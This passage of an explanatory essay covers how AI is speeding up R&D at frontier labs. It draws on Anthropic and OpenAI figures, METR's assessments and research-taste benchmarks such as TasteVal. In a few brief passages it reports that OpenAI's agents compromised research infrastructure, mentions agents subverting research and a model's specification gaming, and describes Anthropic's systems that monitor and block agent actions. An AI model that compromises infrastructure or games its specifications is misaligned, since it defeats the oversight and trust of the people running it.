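Anthropic published most of its figures in *When AI builds itself*. In September 2026 it added an automation index, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company built the index.

| Figure | Date | Method |
|---|---|---|
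| Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's merged code | May 2026 | Share of lines that company records attribute to Claude |
| The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8x as much code per day as in 2024 | April to June 2026 | Count of merged lines |
| Anthropic research staff produced 4x as much with AI as without | March 2026 | Median answer in a poll of 130 people |
| Claude succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended coding sessions | May 2026 | Another Claude judged each session |
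| AI led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work | August 2026 | Claude rated tasks taken from internal records |
| OpenAI's agents did 3.1 workdays for each human workday | August 2026 | Total running time, in 8-hour days |
| The median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of AI a day | August 2026 | Usage at the prices outside customers pay |

Merged code is code that a team has accepted into its shared codebase. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code until February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure may be slightly low because the company's records miss some of Claude's lines, and some of the remaining code was generated automatically rather than written by people. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

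Merged code per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and then began to climb. (Elsewhere in the same piece, Anthropic gives the baseline for the eightfold rise as 2021–2025, which would include the first year of the climb.) Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality.

For the automation index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and grouped them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. In February, less than 1% of the work had reached level 4, where AI "leads" and a person only supervises. By August, more than 90% was at least collaborative, but none was fully autonomous. Since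 Claude did both steps, any consistent bias in how it describes its own work would distort the index.

OpenAI's 3.1 workdays come to about 25 hours of agent time for each day a person works, or roughly one agent running day and night per researcher. Until June, agents' total running time had been lower than people's total working time. The figure measures time rather than output, and an agent may spend part of that time waiting for a test to finish. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

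OpenAI also used an AI classifier to check whether agents did what researchers asked. Success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

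The fourfold gain in Anthropic's poll is the staff's own estimate, and Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. A 2025 randomised trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, showed how far off such estimates can be. Sixteen experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

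The tools in that trial are now long out of date. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, though both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the real gains were probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. But the trial's lesson about self-reports is still useful. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff, it gave the results little weight, partly because the sample was small and it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

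### Optimising code for a fixed goal

Anthropic uses an objective test of how well its models optimise code. With each release, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x on the same code.

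These multiples depend on how inefficient the starting code was, so real training runs won't become 52 times faster. The comparison with a person is more informative, although Anthropic doesn't say how much faster a person could make the code in a week.

In this test, the agent has to find where the program wastes time and think of a faster method that gives the same answers. That is the problem being set, so the agent is doing essential work as well as accidental work. If agents work as feedback circuits, as Brooker suggests, they should do well here, because they can time each attempt as soon as they have written it.

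Faster training code also reduces the waiting. If an agent doubled the speed of the training code in the arithmetic experiment, the runs would take two days instead of four. Combined with writing code eight times faster, this would cut the 20-day project to 11 days, a speed-up of 1.8x instead of 1.5x.

Agents can also complete longer tasks than before. METR measures a task's length by the time skilled people need for it, and estimates the length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Anthropic cites results of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. The result for Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such capabilities were also getting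 harder to measure.

### From more code to faster research

By Brooks's bound, a researcher who spends half their time on code would get less than twice as much research done if they wrote code eight times faster.

This bound is about how fast people write code, whereas Anthropic measured how much code they produce. If each project still needs as much code as before, engineers who merge eight times as much code must be finishing eight times as many projects. Faster coding alone could explain that only if coding had previously filled at least seven-eighths of their time, which seems too high. More likely, agents have also sped up other work, agents use more lines for the same purpose, or much of the new code goes into work that needs little thought per line.

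Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of labour, because by its own account people wouldn't otherwise have done the work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly guessed in October 2025 that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to generate a lot of code with very little value.

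In a simple economic model, code and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other, so research output is proportional to the square root of their product. As a rough estimate, eight times the code with the same amount of other work then gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. The model allows for extra code becoming less useful as it piles up, but it assumes that a line of code does as much as it used to. If agents write twice as many lines for the same function, the useful code has only quadrupled and research output has doubled. Twice as many lines is plausible, because in METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who did tasks both with and without access to AI wrote more lines when they could use it, by a factor somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6.

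Coding agents speed up AI progress less than they speed up researchers, because experiments also need computing power. OpenAI reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but its available computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so agents can't account for all of the increase.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* compares estimates of how much faster researchers would have to work at everything to double the pace of AI progress. It guesses about 5x, and it interprets a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as implying about 8x. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would require roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be about 40x if staff were four times as productive, and Redwood Research considered this far too high.

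| Estimate | Researcher speed-up needed to double progress | Overall speed-up if researchers work 4x faster |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 5x | 1.8x |
| AI Futures Project | 8x | 1.6x |
| Anthropic | 40x | 1.3x |

The last column assumes that each doubling of researchers' speed multiplies the pace of progress by the same factor.

The best outside evidence on overall progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On an index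 that combines many benchmarks, they estimated the rate of improvement at 1.9x the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x.

METR tentatively attributed about 80% of this acceleration to AI, which would mean a speed-up of about 1.7x from AI alone. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4x if METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't fully examine the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

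Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's, although its public wording made it sound lower. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

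These figures count against Anthropic's earlier claim that doubling the pace would take ten times the uplift. The company was close to doubling its pace within months, and staff uplift probably did not grow tenfold in that time. A speed-up of 1.7x fits Redwood Research's guess better, though only loosely. Anthropic ran its poll in March, and better models may have been giving researchers more help by the time METR visited.

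### New work that agents create

Someone has to review all the extra code. If engineers used to spend a tenth of their time reviewing each other's code, reviewing eight times as much at the same speed would take 80% of their time. Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck, and cites Amdahl's law as the reason.

One response is to automate reviewing too. A Claude reviewer now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This is an improvement, since the company's engineers had missed all of those bugs, but most would still have got through.

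Badly written code also makes later work harder. McKinney found that agents began to struggle with earlier agents' code. Anthropic's staff don't fully agree about how serious this is. Many thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. If that trend continues, poor quality will matter less than volume. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion code changes in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week and struggling to add enough capacity.

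Companies also have to monitor the agents themselves. One system at Anthropic checks each action before an agent carries it out. In August 2026 it checked over a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 conversations a week for further checks, but only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers. All this monitoring is accidental complexity, because a perfectly reliable agent wouldn't need it.

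Safeguards sometimes interrupt the research. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The company shut down a service used for training, then restored it with many more restrictions. One kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted their work to the new environment.

### Better measures of automation

Code volume and agent running time don't show how much faster research is going. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics to use together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. Some describe what AI can do, such as tests on research tasks and randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI. Others describe what companies do with it, such as the number of researchers, the division of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour.

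Chan and colleagues also want companies to record how often AI makes high-stakes decisions, how many defects in AI-generated work reviewers miss, and how often AI systems subvert the research process. A rise in both high-stakes use and defects would be more worrying than a rise in either alone. Headcount and computing power are relatively easy to report, but randomised trials and studies of missed defects take much more effort. The paper suggests that companies report commercially sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

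Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its computing power. It chose this metric partly because computing power is among the inputs that outsiders can most easily verify (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

How researchers spend their time is the most useful of the proposed metrics for Brooks's bound. *When AI builds itself* and *Research acceleration* report on code, tokens and agent sessions, but not on how many hours people still spend coding. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time on code. If they still do, producing eight times as much code means they write it eight times as fast, but they have no extra time for other work. If coding now takes a tenth of their time, the same output means they write code 40 times as fast and have 1.8 times as much time for choosing experiments and interpreting results.

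## Research taste: choosing, designing and interpreting experiments

Research taste is skill in choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. It matters more as code gets easier to produce. A team whose agents can implement any experiment still has a limited number of GPUs, so its progress depends on which experiments it chooses to run.

AI models have improved more at some parts of research taste than at others. In 2026 the best models overtook human experts at scoring well on a fixed research problem using little compute. They still interpret noisy results less carefully than experts do, and there is little evidence that they choose better problems.

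### The parts of research taste

In the invented arithmetic study, choosing the problem meant betting that the order of the training text matters, designing the experiment meant planning the 18 runs, and interpreting the results meant deciding whether a three-point gain was real.

Experimental taste is the part of research taste that applies once the problem is fixed, covering design and interpretation. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) makes nearly the same division, comparing strategic taste to choosing which mountain to climb and tactical taste to choosing the route. Noticing that an odd result deserves investigation counts as strategic, even though it happens mid-project. For example, a researcher who sees the benefit of sorted text vanish in the largest model may drop the original question to investigate why.

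At Anthropic, these skills roughly follow seniority. New staff carry out tasks that others specify, more experienced staff work out their own approach to a goal, and the most senior decide which problems are worth working on. The company thinks people have better research taste than AI for now. It also reports that staff working with highly capable models come up with far more ideas than it can pursue, so it has more to choose between.

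Many tests of AI research ability mix taste with implementation. If a benchmark scores only the final result of a research task, a good idea with a bug in the code can get the same score as a poor idea coded perfectly. Yilin Huang argues for testing the two separately in the 2026 position paper *Why AI R&D Benchmarks Need to Measure Research Judgment Separately*, which Jaffe and Sherburn cite for the division they use in *TasteVal*. In Brooks's formula, better implementation raises s, the speed-up of accidental work, while better judgment raises e, the speed-up of essential work, so a combined score can't show which of them has changed.

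*Measuring AI R&D Automation* also calls for more tests outside software engineering, such as tests of how well models generate and select ideas. Most earlier tests of research judgment asked models to rank finished papers, or checked whether the models' ideas resembled papers that later did well. *TasteVal* instead has models choose experiments before anyone knows the results, and then runs the experiments.

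### How TasteVal separates ideas from code

In *TasteVal* (October 2026), the model under test is the Researcher, which designs the experiments. The coding agent, called the Coder, is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8. The Researcher can't run experiments itself or see the Coder's code, so being a good programmer doesn't help it.

Two more AI models keep the Researcher and Coder roles separate. The first checks each description and rejects it if it dictates the code or leaves research decisions to the Coder. In the data-selection project, for example, a Researcher could not just ask for whichever filter works best on Zulu, because the choice would then depend on the Coder's research taste. The second rejects reports that contain research advice or scores from the hidden test set. The Researcher sees only its score on a separate validation set, but its final result is determined by the test set.

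The eight tasks cover text and images. They include choosing training data, training language models, predicting human preferences and making models resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch so no solutions would exist online, and made sure the best achievable scores were far above what an expert could reach.

They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours studying the relevant field before starting. The experts then directed the same Coder under the same rules and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

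Only time when the GPU was busy counted towards the budget of 40 H100-hours. A Researcher could therefore think for as long as it liked between experiments, within the overall limit of 120 hours, but had to choose its experiments carefully.

### The compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn measure a Researcher's experimental taste by how much experimental compute it needs to reach a given score. The compute multiplier is the amount the expert baseline needs to reach that score divided by the amount the Researcher needs.

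Suppose scores are scaled so that a naive solution gets 0 and the best expert finishes at 1. The expert takes all 40 hours to reach 1, while a model reaches 1 after 20 hours and finishes at 1.5. The comparison uses the lower of the two final scores, which is 1, so the model's compute multiplier is the expert's 40 hours divided by the model's 20, or 2x. A weaker model might take all 40 hours to reach 0.5, a score the expert reached after 8 hours. Its multiplier is 8/40, or 0.2x.

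A second measure, the performance multiplier, compares only the final scores, without accounting for compute. It would be 1.5x for the first model and 0.5x for the second.

Each model ran six times on each task, and its compute multiplier is a geometric mean over runs and then over tasks, so 4x on one task and 0.25x on another average out to 1x. The human baseline is the best expert on each task, so 1x is a demanding standard.

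A 2x multiplier means reaching a score in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't mean that half as many GPUs would reach that score in the same time. A longer run gives the Researcher more chances to learn from one result before choosing the next experiment, whereas extra GPUs only allow more experiments in each round.

Comparing every model directly with the experts would also fail at the extremes. All models that finish below the expert's first submission would get the same multiplier, however bad they were. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert the results into expert units.

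### What the models scored

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. The table gives some of the results, with 95% confidence intervals for the compute multiplier.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30x (1.15–4.37) | 1.14x |
| Fable 5.1 | 1.72x (0.75–3.70) | 1.09x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60x (0.77–3.02) | 1.13x |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29x (0.69–2.33) | 1.11x |
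| Best human expert per task | 1x | 1x |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84x (0.45–1.78) | 1.01x |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28x (0.16–0.54) | 0.70x |
| o1 | 0.07x (0.03–0.14) | 0.22x |
| GPT-4 | 0.03x (0.01–0.08) | 0.22x |

Opus 5.5 is the only one of these models whose whole interval lies above the expert baseline. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one task, but its result barely changes, to 2.25x, if scoring uses only the other seven.

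The models were much cheaper than the experts. An average Opus 5.5 run cost $282, including the Coder and the GPU, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run, most of which was salary.

From 2023 to December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled every 14.0 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (95% CI 1.7–5.0), which would be 16x in a year. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, or about 1.8x a year, with no statistically significant acceleration.

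These two trends are compatible if scores level off towards the end of a run, because a small gain in the final score then corresponds to a large gain in the compute multiplier. Suppose the expert reaches 0.9 after 15 hours and takes another 25 to reach 1. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a compute multiplier of 15/40, or about 0.4x, while one that finishes at 1 has a multiplier of 1x. Something like this seems to have happened between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, where the final score rose by 13% but the compute multiplier nearly tripled.

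The faster trend therefore mainly describes how quickly models reach scores that experts can also reach. It does not mean that research results get 16 times better each year. The trend covers less than a year of releases, though it holds up fairly well when Jaffe and Sherburn vary their methods. They also use these figures in forecasts of an intelligence explosion.

Splitting the work between two agents might have hidden some of the models' ability, because researchers often learn from writing the code and watching it run. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Opus 4.8 do both jobs itself. It scored 0.80x, compared with 0.84x under the split, a difference well within the uncertainty. Working alone, it started about three times as many training runs and cost about half as much, but it checked its score half as often.

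Opus 5.0 did better when it thought for longer, scoring 0.58x at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97x at medium and 1.29x at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried making it write at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. It began to predict numerical results, list conditions for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely. On six tasks, this made it 1.38 times as efficient as it was at the highest normal setting, although the interval (0.86–2.18) includes 1, so there may have been no improvement. The gains across the normal settings suggest that a good part of experimental taste is ordinary careful reasoning, which a company can buy more of.

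### Noise, predictions and new ideas

The experts handled random variation better than the models. In their first experiment, the best experts repeated the same training to measure how much the score varied, and they later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

The experts also usually changed one thing per experiment and sometimes stopped a run that was going badly. Fable 5.1 put several training runs into one experiment and cancelled runs almost only when there was a bug. Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen tasks with low-noise scoring, so carelessness about noise probably hurt the models' results less here than it would in research with noisier scoring.

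The models' ability to predict experimental results has improved more slowly than the compute multiplier. They have closed about half the gap between a simple guess and the best possible accuracy, and at the current rate they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. Better prediction therefore probably explains little of the sudden improvement since December 2025.

The winning ideas weren't new. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model sort 540 final submissions, 30 from each of 18 models, into four classes:

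| Class | What the submission did |
|---|---|
| Tuned | Followed an existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings |
| Composed | Combined published components that nobody had put together before |
| Modified | Changed the structure of at least one published component |
| Invented | Used at least one component that didn't exist in the literature |

None of the 540 was invented, nor were any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. None of the experts' submissions was invented either (20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified), so the result is weak evidence that models lack an originality that people have. It does show that a Researcher can beat the experts on these tasks by combining known methods well. Submissions from the more successful runs were more often composed or modified, while those from the older models were mostly tuned.

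### Taste or metric optimisation?

One could object that *TasteVal* measures how well a model optimises a metric, while taste is what researchers need when nobody has given them a metric and they must decide what would count as progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn accept part of this. All their tasks have a fast, accurate score, and none requires choosing a problem. On a METR scale of 16 factors that make real work messy, their tasks average 7.5, compared with about 3.7 for an earlier set of METR's tasks. But Jaffe and Sherburn did the rating themselves, and they acknowledge that the factors their tasks lack are among the most important in frontier research.

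Still, a metric shows an experiment's value only after someone has chosen and run it, and 40 GPU-hours is not enough to try everything. Older models such as o1 often took their first working solution and tried different settings, as the objection describes. That got o1 a multiplier of 0.07x. To do better, a model has to guess which kinds of change are promising and learn from the ones that fail. Most researchers would call this at least part of taste.

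Jaffe and Sherburn reran four tasks with the metric withheld, which is a more direct test because the Researchers got no feedback from the hidden score. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12x to 0.54x, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14x to 0.057x. So roughly half of the measured efficiency depended on having the metric, although with only four tasks neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts always had the metric, and they might also have lost half their efficiency without it. Newer models kept their large lead over older ones, which is hard to explain if they had only become better at exploiting a known score.

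The objection is right about choosing problems, which *TasteVal* leaves out entirely. For designing experiments it seems too strong.

### Choosing the next step in real research

Anthropic has tested Claude's research judgment on work that often had no score to optimise. It used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a model did badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back for a while. It showed various Claude models only the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

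The test covered nine models, from Claude 3 Haiku onwards. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, improved on the researcher's choice in 51% of 129 moments. In April 2026, Mythos Preview did so in 64%.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher's choice was poor, and almost any sensible alternative can beat a known mistake, so the result does not show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic acknowledges this, and it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

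The two results together give a rough idea of how a model would do across a whole session. If a share f of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong, the model's suggestion is better in

0.64f + 0.20(1 − f)

of cases. If a tenth of decisions are detours, this comes to 24%, and if a quarter are, to 31%. The model would match the researcher only if about 68% of the researcher's decisions were detours, which seems implausibly high for skilled staff. This calculation leaves out the many decisions that are neither very good nor very bad, and it assumes that the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview. But it suggests that in spring 2026, researchers still made better decisions on the whole.

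The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because the selection was the same for both models. A model that loses most comparisons can still be useful as a second opinion if the researcher can recognise when its suggestion is better.

A Claude model acting as judge might favour suggestions that resemble its own. The test on strong moves partly checked for this, and a judge that simply preferred Claude would not have given the researchers 80% of the wins. A subtler problem is that the judge was told how the researcher's choice had turned out but had to predict the result of the model's, because nobody ran the alternatives. In *TasteVal*, by contrast, every experiment that counted was run.

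### Choosing problems

It is hard to measure whether someone chooses good problems, because a good choice may take years to pay off. *TastyBench*, an early attempt from December 2025, used citations as a substitute. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good outputs. Removing those that weren't about better algorithms for mathematics, coding and reasoning left 38. For each paper, the benchmark fits a line to its citations over the first 15 months,

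citations(t) = a + bt

where b is the citation velocity, the number of new citations per month. A language model then reads short descriptions of two papers' core ideas, without the results, and recommends one of the projects. Many such comparisons produce a ranking, and the model's score is the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by citation velocity.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly. Telling them that citations were all that mattered didn't help, and neither did giving them longer descriptions. Even with each paper's full introduction and methods section, which often hint at the results, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of only 0.525.

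Mahajan and colleagues concluded that these models did not have superhuman taste. No people took the test, so the researchers did not conclude that the models were worse than people. Citations also depend on factors like the authors' fame and computing power, not only on the idea. Every paper on the list had succeeded well enough to be published, so the test couldn't show whether a model would recognise a dead end.

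In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) introduced a newer test called SnyderBench, named after Jim Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics who was one of Hall's advisers. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model made 15 attempts after reading summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples of good taste. In blind comparisons, AI graders and doctoral students then judged the proposals against condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which question would teach them more.

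GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, and almost every model released before 2026 lost more often than it won. Since January 2026, nearly all frontier models have won more often than they lost. Early models typically proposed comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although such states usually differ in other ways. The 2026 models looked for natural experiments, in which otherwise similar places are treated differently because of chance or an arbitrary rule. This improvement began at about the same time as the faster trend in *TasteVal*, although the field and grading method were different.

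The models' questions didn't improve in the same way, and graders mostly found them less valuable than Snyder's. But the human graders didn't consistently agree about which questions were good, so Hall and Myers can't tell whether the models lack a sense of what is important or there is no common standard for them to meet.

The comparison also disadvantaged the models, because Snyder's highly cited papers are the successes of a long career, whereas the models' proposals were the unfiltered output of 15 attempts. But it favored them in one respect: they only had to write convincing proposals, while Snyder had carried out his designs with real data, and a design can fail once someone looks for the data.

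In AI safety, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences between research proposals 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Together, these tests suggest that models are worse than people at choosing problems, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence about designing experiments.

### Can models learn taste?

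Experimental taste mostly deals with essential difficulties, in Brooks's sense, but some of it deals with accidental ones. For example, researchers would need less care with noise if training runs gave the same result every time. An essential skill can still be automated, as chess was, and a model might learn experimental taste from enough examples of good and bad choices.

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to teach taste to a language model using citations. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers. Both papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had received significantly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one. Reinforcement learning gave it a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 for picking the other.

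In testing, the model judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and had to be right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. A version trained only on computer science papers also got better at judging physics papers, improving from 64.4% to 70.9%.

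The model might have learned to recognise famous laboratories or fashionable topics instead of good ideas. Tong and colleagues checked this with pairs of papers linked to the same academic or on very similar topics, and the gains from training were still 8 to 12 percentage points. Training also made the model better at predicting which submissions to a major machine-learning conference had received higher review scores, although it had learned only from citations.

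These results look much better than those in *TastyBench*, but the task was easier. The papers in each pair differed clearly in citations, whereas *TastyBench* involved ranking 38 papers on one narrow subject. Abstracts also usually include how well a method worked, so a model that reads them is partly judging a result. A researcher choosing a problem has to decide before there is a result.

Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach other models to propose ideas. Given a published paper, the model proposes several follow-up projects, and the judge compares each with all the others. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. With eight ideas, for example, one that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5/7.

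A panel of three language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the untrained version's 81.5% of the time. The figure was still 73.0% when the model was trained against a judge with no citation training. Most of the improvement therefore came from training against any judge, and less from the judge's citation training. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the training may only have made them more appealing to language models.

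Learning depends on feedback, and some parts of research taste get much more of it than others. A Researcher in *TasteVal* learns within hours whether an experiment worked. Citations take years to accumulate, and they go to work that other researchers find useful or fashionable, which isn't always the most important work. When experts disagree, as they do on the questions in SnyderBench, a model has no clear signal to learn from. These differences would explain why models got good at designing studies before they got good at choosing questions. If so, models are likely to improve more slowly at choosing questions, but the skill isn't out of reach.

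Companies could improve models' experimental taste faster by training them on internal research records, which contain many decisions and their outcomes. Jaffe and Sherburn think AI companies may not yet be training directly for experimental taste, in which case the progress so far would be a by-product of general improvement. It is unclear how far such training would carry over to problems without a quick, reliable score. A *TASTE* co-author, discussing the work on the forum LessWrong, considers this uncertain for both capabilities and safety research.

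## New ideas: whether agents can originate a method

Coding agents are good at tuning, which means adjusting the settings of an existing method. The best models also have good experimental taste, so they choose well among existing methods. Insight is the ability to invent a new method. AI systems showed insight in mathematics several times in 2026. In machine learning, they have improved existing methods but failed the most direct tests of whether they can invent a new one.

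It's easy to mistake taste for insight, where taste means good judgment about which ideas to test. In the CIFAR-10 speedrun, contestants compete to train a model to 94% accuracy on a set of small labelled photographs in the least time. Fulcrum, a group building a benchmark for AI R&D, entered three AI models and described the results in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*. Fable 5 cut the record from 1.98 seconds to 1.83 by training on shrunken images first and full-sized ones later. This trick is common in work on ImageNet, a much larger collection, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR records. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also thought of the trick but never tried it. Opus 4.8 wrongly believed that a published solution already used it.

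Whether an idea is new also depends on whose knowledge we compare it with. An agent that works out a published method it has never seen shows the same ability as the original inventor, even if nobody else learns anything from it. Researchers can therefore test for insight by checking whether an agent can rediscover known methods.

### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps a person pick apples. The robot is cheap and fast, and it may find apples that the person missed, but it can only reach the lower branches.

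Let λ be the share of apples within the robot's reach. H and A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and h and a are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples. Then

apples remaining = λe^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)e^(−hH)

The first term covers the low apples, which agents and people can both pick. The second covers the high apples, which only people can pick, so it stays the same however much a company spends on agents.

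Suppose agents can reach 40% of the possible improvements and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. With h = 1 and a = 10 per $100,000, the share of improvements found is:

| Total spending | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 25% | 10% | 25% |
| $50,000 | 40% | 39% | 52% |
| $100,000 | 40% | 63% | 71% |
| $200,000 | 40% | 86% | 89% |

Agents are ahead up to about $50,000 and then stop. The best plan is to spend on agents until another dollar would achieve more if it went to people, which happens at

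A = (1/a) × ln(λ(a − h) / ((1 − λ)h))

or about $18,000 in this example. A second $50,000 spent on the same agent would buy almost nothing. As Cunningham and Shetty put it, one agent can be as good as one human, but two agents are not as good as two humans.

Most economic models of AI-assisted research treat AI either as a multiplier of researchers' productivity or as a replacement for them, and in both cases better AI makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, a new generation of agents causes a jump, then progress returns to the human pace until a more capable generation arrives. Real progress would look smoother, because companies release AI models often and people also use them as assistants. The apple-picking model also omits the new things to optimise that human discoveries give agents.

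Agents could keep improving on their own only if easy improvements were plentiful enough. Cunningham and Shetty measure agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Each doubling of that length would have to lead to improvements that more than doubled it again in the next generation.

One weakness is that the model defines a low apple as any apple an agent can pick. If an agent made a profound discovery tomorrow, that would only mean, under the model, that the robot had become taller, so we can't use the model to determine whether agents are capable of insight. But it does predict that any given agent's returns will fall off sharply while people's continue, and this can be tested.

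### Shallow and deep improvements

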